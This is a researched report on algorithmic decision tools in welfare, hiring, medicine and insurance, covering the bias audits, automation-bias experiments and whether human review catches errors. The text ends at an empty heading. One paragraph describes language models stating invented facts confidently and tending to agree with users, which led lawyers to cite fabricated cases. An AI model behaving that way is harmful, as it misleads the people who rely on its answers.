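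When the city tried the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the inputs had not been enough to prevent these disparities. The city then ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were also biased, but against women and Dutch nationals.

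To repair the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Each case normally counts equally in training, but the team gave cases that had deserved investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. If having several addresses on file is more common among non-Western applicants, cases that deserved investigation then carry a smaller share of the weight among cases with that trait, so the model learns to treat it as less suspicious.

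The repair worked on the measure the city had chosen. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Dutch government's algorithm register that, on almost all sensitive characteristics, the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now". But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially, as had the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model balanced for migrants overall might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

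In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to the investigators and was no better than caseworkers at identifying the right people. That last comparison is the least certain, because the two accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot.

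Lighthouse Reports convincingly explains the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants and could easily have been raised. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting had balanced wrong flags among one set of past applicants, which did not guarantee the same balance among new ones. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in seven. The journalists could not examine individual records because privacy law required the city to run their tests and return only totals. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

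Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about another year to work on it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals the city itself had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regards going back as a decision in its own right. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in screening. Stopping the model is easy to defend because it flagged more people without finding a larger share of errors, but the evidence on bias alone gives much less reason to prefer the caseworkers.

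### Bias audits in New York City

Amsterdam chose to test its model, but New York City has required some employers to test theirs since July 2023. Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for hiring or promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias, and must post the results on its website and notify applicants. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

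The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look closer. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chose well, so it cannot reveal any of the errors that ProPublica and Northpointe argued over. Employers could rarely measure those errors anyway, because they don't find out how rejected candidates would have done.

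For tools that give each candidate a score, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity, but an employer that interviews only the top ten will see no women. Filippi and colleagues work for an audit firm, Holistic AI, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave much to the auditor's judgement, including how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

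Employers have published few audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The search could not show how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two firms could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

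The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* suggests that a lawyer may consider it safer to break the posting rule than to publish a bad result, which could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, as the rules allow. Most of these omissions affected Indigenous groups.

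The city did little to find out what was missing. The law gave its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to look for violations, so enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, who usually cannot tell that a tool has scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

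Enforcement may now become stricter. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a department with a bigger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit showed severe bias could post the result, keep using the tool and still comply with that law, though other discrimination laws would also apply.

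## Why people follow wrong recommendations

New York's audits examine a tool's scores, but a recruiter often decides what to do with them and may notice when one is wrong. Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people notice such errors by giving them incorrect automated advice. They have repeatedly found that many people follow it.

### Commission and omission

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a caseworker demands money from an honest claimant because the tool flagged the claim. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool gave no warning, as when a caseworker approves an overpaid claim that the tool didn't flag.

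A caseworker who confirms a wrong flag may or may not have looked at the evidence. Suppose the claimant's pay records show that the flag is wrong. A complacent caseworker confirms it without opening the records. A deferential one reads them, sees that they clear the claimant, and confirms the flag anyway because she assumes the tool is more likely to be right. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the failure to check "weak" automation bias and the deference "strong" automation bias. It associates the weak form with negligence and the strong form with giving up one's own judgement. The agency's files will rarely show which occurred, because both caseworkers confirmed the same flag.

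During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues also limit the term automation bias to cases in which contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction that no instrument contradicts has made an error, but under their definition it is not automation bias.

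### Experiments in the cockpit

The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published one of the best-known experiments in 1999. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep it on a moving target. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

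Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one of these students resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If those rates held, the aid would do more harm than good once it was wrong on more than about one event in five. That calculation counts every error equally, which would be a poor assumption in a real cockpit.

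On average, the students guessed that the aid had announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore underestimate a system's reliability and still rely on it too much.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, yet they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier simulation, which Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss, pilots received a checklist with a wrong instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% followed the instruction,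 compared with 25% of those using a traditional one.

### Why people stop checking

A tool's good record gives people a reason to check it less, because the fewer errors it makes, the longer each one takes to find. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to check a recommendation. If the tool is wrong one time in ten, she will find an error every 100 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong one time in 200, finding an error will take her more than 33 hours on average.

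A caseworker who reviews a tool's recommendations learns little about rare errors from her own experience. A tool that is wrong one time in 50 has a better than one-in-three chance of getting its first 50 recommendations right, and by then she may have concluded that it doesn't make mistakes. Checking less can be a sensible use of her time overall, but when she misses an error, the claimant bears the consequences.

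Workload adds to the problem, since a person who is steering an aircraft or clearing a queue has less attention to spare. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as interpreting a heart tracing. Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that if an organisation leaves its staff no time to check, the resulting errors are not automation bias. Their example is Lavender, which produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some targets, which Jovchevski and colleagues call wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

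Some people follow a system because they think it is cleverer than they are, or because they feel it shares the responsibility. In Skitka's experiment, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they said this after the flights, so some may have been explaining errors they had already made. Bias also tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of just helping with the analysis, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss.

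Language models can sound authoritative even when they are wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models state invented facts in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. The models also tend to agree with their users, which gives people less reason to question an answer. In one American case, lawyers submitted a court brief that cited six cases invented by a language model.

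Psychologists disagree about whether people follow wrong recommendations mainly to save effort or because they trust the machine too much. Skitka's group thinks saving effort is the main cause. In an earlier study by the group, believing in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice, but in later work the relationship was weak. The group argues that participants in the earlier study had all the facts in front of them, so checking took little effort and trust mattered more, whereas attention and effort matter more when facts are harder to get. This seems plausible, and it would mean that complacency is the bigger danger for a caseworker who has to request a file, while deference is the bigger danger for a doctor who already has the scan on her screen.

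The two kinds of error may also have different causes. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that teaching people about both errors reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" partly for this reason, warning that it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

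### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments show how much wrong advice can affect experts in their own field. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine what care a patient needs next. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

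| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These five radiologists had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. The table compares accuracy with right and wrong advice, but doesn't show accuracy with no advice. Correct suggestions probably contributed to the 80% accuracy, so the wrong ones probably lowered accuracy by less than 60 percentage points.

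In a smaller study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The test set included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without the tool and 39% with it, an increase in errors of omission.

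Errors of commission did not increase. On 14 cases where the tool wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool, up from 21% without it. The readers may have become less willing to recall patients in the second round, which would lead them to clear more healthy women but also miss more cancers. The absence of marks from the tool may therefore not explain the entire fall in cancers found.

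Chen's team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the tool than without it (0.44 versus 0.47 times a second), and for slightly less time. These changes were small compared with the fall in cancers found, so some readers may have looked at the images almost as carefully as before but judged them differently. However, an average over a whole case cannot show whether they looked at the tumour.

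Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training in how to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critically evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

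Doctors given unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9% on a scale that covered both their reasoning and their diagnosis. Doctors given advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because the second group's score includes three cases with sound advice. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, it scored only about 62% on the other three. The result is still relevant now that newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, because the study tested how doctors responded to errors the researchers had planted.

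### Recruiters and biased advice

Hiring is different because there is often no single right answer to check a recommendation against. In a University of Washington experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people chose between job candidates with recommendations from a racially biased AI system. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time when they had its recommendations.

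The 90% figure is the maximum, not an average, but it shows how over-reliance can turn a biased output into a biased decision. A pilot can check an alert against the gauges, but a recruiter choosing between two good résumés has no similar way to check a recommendation. Each choice can look reasonable by itself, and the bias becomes visible only when somebody looks at many choices together.

### Loss of skill

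Over-reliance may also affect people's work when the system is switched off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced a tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics used the tool only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

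Before doctors started using the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second group. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The fall also makes it harder to judge how much the tool helps. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was above the 22.4% they found without it in the same months but below their original rate of 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of such tools if the doctors in the comparison group had become used to AI.

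The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not assign clinics at random to start using it. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

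Other details make the result less alarming. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, and doctors found eight cancers after the change compared with six before. The detection rate fell most at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who work with AI may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They consider this safe only if hospitals make sure that doctors can still work without the system. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors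 describe the study as "hypothesis-generating".

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell back to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better or worse than when they had started.

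Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Norwegian study also lasted much longer, and ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence so far gives hospitals a reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't show that AI generally makes doctors worse.

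### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Jovchevski and colleagues describe later studies in which people ignored or overrode an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, although it outperformed them. People tend to forgive a program's errors less readily than a person's. If someone abandons a program that is right 80% of the time for their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, their error rate rises from 20% to 30%.

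Algorithm aversion is a problem for tools that produce many false alarms. A caseworker who learned that three in four of the welfare tool's flags were wrong might begin to dismiss even the correct ones. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the AI's sound signal disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that aversion may help explain why experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI, though the tool may also have had little to offer them.

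The same person may show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, rejecting a system after seeing it fail but accepting its advice when its errors are hard to see. Some experiments find that people prefer advice from an algorithm to the same advice from a person. Designers therefore can't assume that users will always trust a system too much, or always too little. A warning that makes users more suspicious could lead them to follow less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

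### Measuring reliance

Ideally, people rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, calls this "trust calibration". The students who underestimated Skitka's aid showed that asking people how much they trust a system is not enough to measure this calibration. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treat over-reliance as something people do, not as a feeling or attitude.

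One way to measure it is to have people answer alone, show them the advice, and let them change their answer. Suppose a caseworker does this for 100 claims, deciding yes or no on each:

| Her first answer | The tool's advice | Claims | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

She switched to the tool's answer in 6 of the 10 cases where she was right and it was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 60%. She kept her own answer in 5 of the 20 cases where she was wrong and the tool was right, an under-reliance rate of 25%. Her final score was 79, above the 70 she would have got alone but just below the tool's 80. If she had always known whether to trust herself or the tool, she would have scored 90.

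Her final answer matches the tool's in 91 of the 100 cases. A manager who tracked only agreement could not tell whether that figure was good or bad, because it counts both the correct and the wrong advice she accepted.

Asking people for an answer before showing them the recommendation makes them think about the case first, whereas in most workplaces they see the recommendation straight away. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving advice to only one of two groups, as Skitka did. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) similarly compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. Such comparisons show how the advice affected the group, but not which individuals would have been right without it.

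Experimenters also have to plant far more errors than a good system would make, or they would need thousands of cases. The aid in Skitka's study was wrong on 12% of events, Dratsch's supposed AI on 30% of the main set of mammograms, and the altered ChatGPT advice on half the cases. If people check less when errors are rare, these studies may underestimate over-reliance at work. The experiments could also overestimate it, because volunteers know that no patient or passenger will be hurt.

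Language models make measurement even harder. A score or a flag is either right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A doctor might accept a model's diagnosis, reject its proposed treatment and overlook an error in its summary of the patient's history. When someone asks for advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no correct answer to compare their decision with.

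## Whether human review catches the system's errors

Organisations often respond to concerns about a tool's errors by promising that a person will check its output. How much protection this gives depends on which outputs the reviewer sees and how many of the wrong ones she catches.

### The arithmetic of review

An agency can truthfully say that a human makes every final decision whether its reviewers catch most of the system's errors or only a few. The welfare agency's tool in the earlier example screened 10,000 claims and flagged 650, of which 160 were overpaid and 490 were not. Suppose caseworkers review every flag. The agency still wrongly accuses 147 people if they overturn 70% of the wrong flags, and 441 if they overturn 10%.

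Reviewers also overturn some correct flags. Caseworkers who clear 343 honest claimants might also clear 16 overpaid claimants by mistake, leaving 144 correct accusations and 147 wrong ones. Even with fairly good review, about half of the agency's remaining accusations would be wrong.

Reviewers never see the 40 overpaid claims that the tool missed. To find them, staff would have to read all 9,350 unflagged claims. At ten minutes a file, that would take nearly 1,560 hours, or 39 hours for each overpaid claim. An agency may reasonably decide that a few overpayments are not worth the effort, but a hospital that reviews only flagged scans has the same gap and could leave patients undiagnosed.

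A second check helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose a caseworker judging claims without the tool would wrongly suspect 5% of honest claimants, the same rate as the tool. If her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, she will confirm about 5% of the 490 wrong flags, and the agency will accuse about 25 honest people. If she misjudges exactly the same claims as the tool, she will confirm all 490. Testing her accuracy without the tool would give the same result in both cases.

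A reviewer tends to make the same errors as the tool when both rely on the same information. If a caseworker sees only the tool's summary of monthly income, a seasonal worker flagged by the tool will look suspicious to her too. If she phones the employer, she has evidence the tool lacked. The review also stops being independent if she adopts the tool's answer instead of making her own judgement.

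### Green's argument against oversight rules

Many governments allow officials to use an algorithm on condition that a human oversees the algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that take this approach. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can override the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

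Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably catch an automated system's errors. Police in London who used live face recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. The power to override an algorithm doesn't guarantee better decisions either. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Several studies also found that judges were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

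He also argues that oversight rules themselves do harm, by making a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt and by moving responsibility from the agency's leaders to its front-line staff. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, the reoffending score discussed earlier, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors, and upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if scores may only support decisions that judges would have made anyway, there is no reason to use them. To improve sentencing, the scores have to change some sentences, and then the judge's independence is no longer a complete safeguard.

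Green concludes that if officials would have to override a tool often to make it safe, the agency should fix it or stop using it. He wants agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before they use it.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The best evidence against a sweeping version of Green's first claim comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted chance of removal is above a set threshold, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

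The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so staff had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done between August 2016 and December 2017. The tool had influenced their decisions. Staff investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% before the tool was introduced.

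But staff sometimes overrode the tool. They investigated 66% of the reports it labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, and for only 15% of the others they visited in that range.

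Staff rejected 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, which is useful but still leaves 57% in place. If the welfare agency's caseworkers rejected wrong labels at the same rate, they would still wrongly accuse 279 people. Staff also rejected about a third of all mandatory labels, so part of the 43% reflects a general willingness to disagree with the labels.

Call workers could make these corrections because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience may have mattered, and they leave open whether newer staff would do as well. Unlike at the welfare agency, a worker judged every report, whatever its score, so staff had a chance to catch the ones the tool underrated.

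In the study, a score is wrong if it differs from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs. The results therefore show that staff could compensate for a data fault, but they are weaker evidence on whether staff would notice a mistake in the model itself, such as a badly chosen label. Green knew of the study and contrasted it with a larger set of less encouraging results. These findings are compatible if oversight works in some offices and not in others, which strengthens his case for demanding evidence about each office.

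### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. In more than 95% of the human–AI set-ups, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, which is the usual form of human review.

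The pooled results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in units of standard deviation so that studies with different scales can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, a small effect). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

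One team of researchers obtained both results with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best where the reviewer is more skilled than the tool, but one of the main reasons to buy a tool is that it is more accurate than people. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so they probably now outperform people on more tasks, as they did with the hotel reviews but not with the birds.

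This finding does not justify removing the reviewer whenever the tool is more accurate. An average counts every error equally, but a reviewer who makes several trivial mistakes may still be worth her salary if she stops one family from losing its home. Many of the experiments also used students or online workers on tasks that researchers had picked, and most gave participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. A caseworker who has spent years with one tool may do better, provided she finds out when she was wrong.

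### Review in 1.2 seconds

All of this assumes that the reviewer looks at the case. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. PXDX is a list of tests and procedures matched with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for them, and a computer picks out claims that do not match. In many states a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the denials. According to former employees, they signed them in batches without opening the patients' files. One of the doctors said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

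Cigna's internal records showed that its doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, which would have required roughly 150 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of cases handled. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

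Proper review would also have undermined the system's purpose. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Having a doctor read each file could easily have cost more than that.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. If people with good claims appeal no more often than others, at least 95% of wrongful denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. One patient who persisted, a doctor, waited seven months for an outside reviewer to rule that his $350 vitamin D test had been medically necessary.

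Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. The Hospitalist reported that two members later sued in California, accusing the company of failing to review claims properly.

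Cigna's doctors had no time to check these denials, and errors made for that reason are not really automation bias. Training the doctors to be more sceptical would have changed little unless Cigna had also given them fewer claims and more time.

### What improves review

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the tool's advice protects their independence. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that this kind of measure reduces over-reliance. But reviewers then have to work through every case themselves. At ten minutes each, the agency's 650 flagged claims would take about 108 hours.

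Another difficulty arises if caseworkers receive only flagged claims, because they then know the tool's decision as soon as a file arrives. To hide that decision, the agency would have to mix in unflagged claims. Adding 650 of these at random would double the work and find only about three of the 40 missed overpayments, but it would also give the agency its first direct evidence of how many it was missing.

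Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more. An explanation seems to help if it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. "High risk because of income pattern" doesn't give a caseworker an easy way to check the flag, but a link to the three payslips that triggered it might let her see within a minute that the claimant picks fruit every summer.

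Feedback may matter too. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when people received both explanations and the correct answers (*g* = 0.30), but tended to do worse than it when people received only explanations (*g* = −0.31). The first figure rests on only 24 results and could be due to chance. None of the studies tested the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between them may also explain the gap.

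Another remedy is to let the tool decide clear cases and send uncertain ones to people, who then have more time for each. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention one such method for medical diagnosis that was more accurate than either people or the machine alone. But only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their average result, although positive (*g* = 0.22), could easily have been due to chance. People also won't catch errors that the tool makes with high confidence. If it wrongly gives seasonal workers very high scores, their claims will count as clear cases and no one will review them.

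Managers can also plant test cases with known errors among the real ones. This measures how many errors each reviewer catches and gives her feedback that ordinary casework rarely provides. Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. A caseworker who catches 14 of them has a measured rate of 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%, but the test takes about 17 hours of her time. The agency must also make sure that no planted case leads to a real letter.

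Tracking how often reviewers overrule the tool is much cheaper, because the agency's software already records it. Some European guidance treats very rare disagreement as a sign that a decision is in effect fully automated. A rate close to zero is certainly a warning when three in four flags are wrong. But a higher rate may mean little, as a comparison of two groups of caseworkers shows:

| | Careful caseworkers | Caseworkers who overturn flags at random |
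|---|---|---|
| Flags overturned | 359 of 650 (55%) | 359 of 650 (55%) |
| Honest claimants still accused | 147 | 219 |
| Overpaid claims cleared by mistake | 16 | 88 |

A target for overrides would be worse than no target, because staff could meet it without reading anything. The override rate is informative only if the agency also checks whether the overrides were right, either by reviewing a sample of decisions or by planting test cases.

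### Whether a model can replace the reviewer

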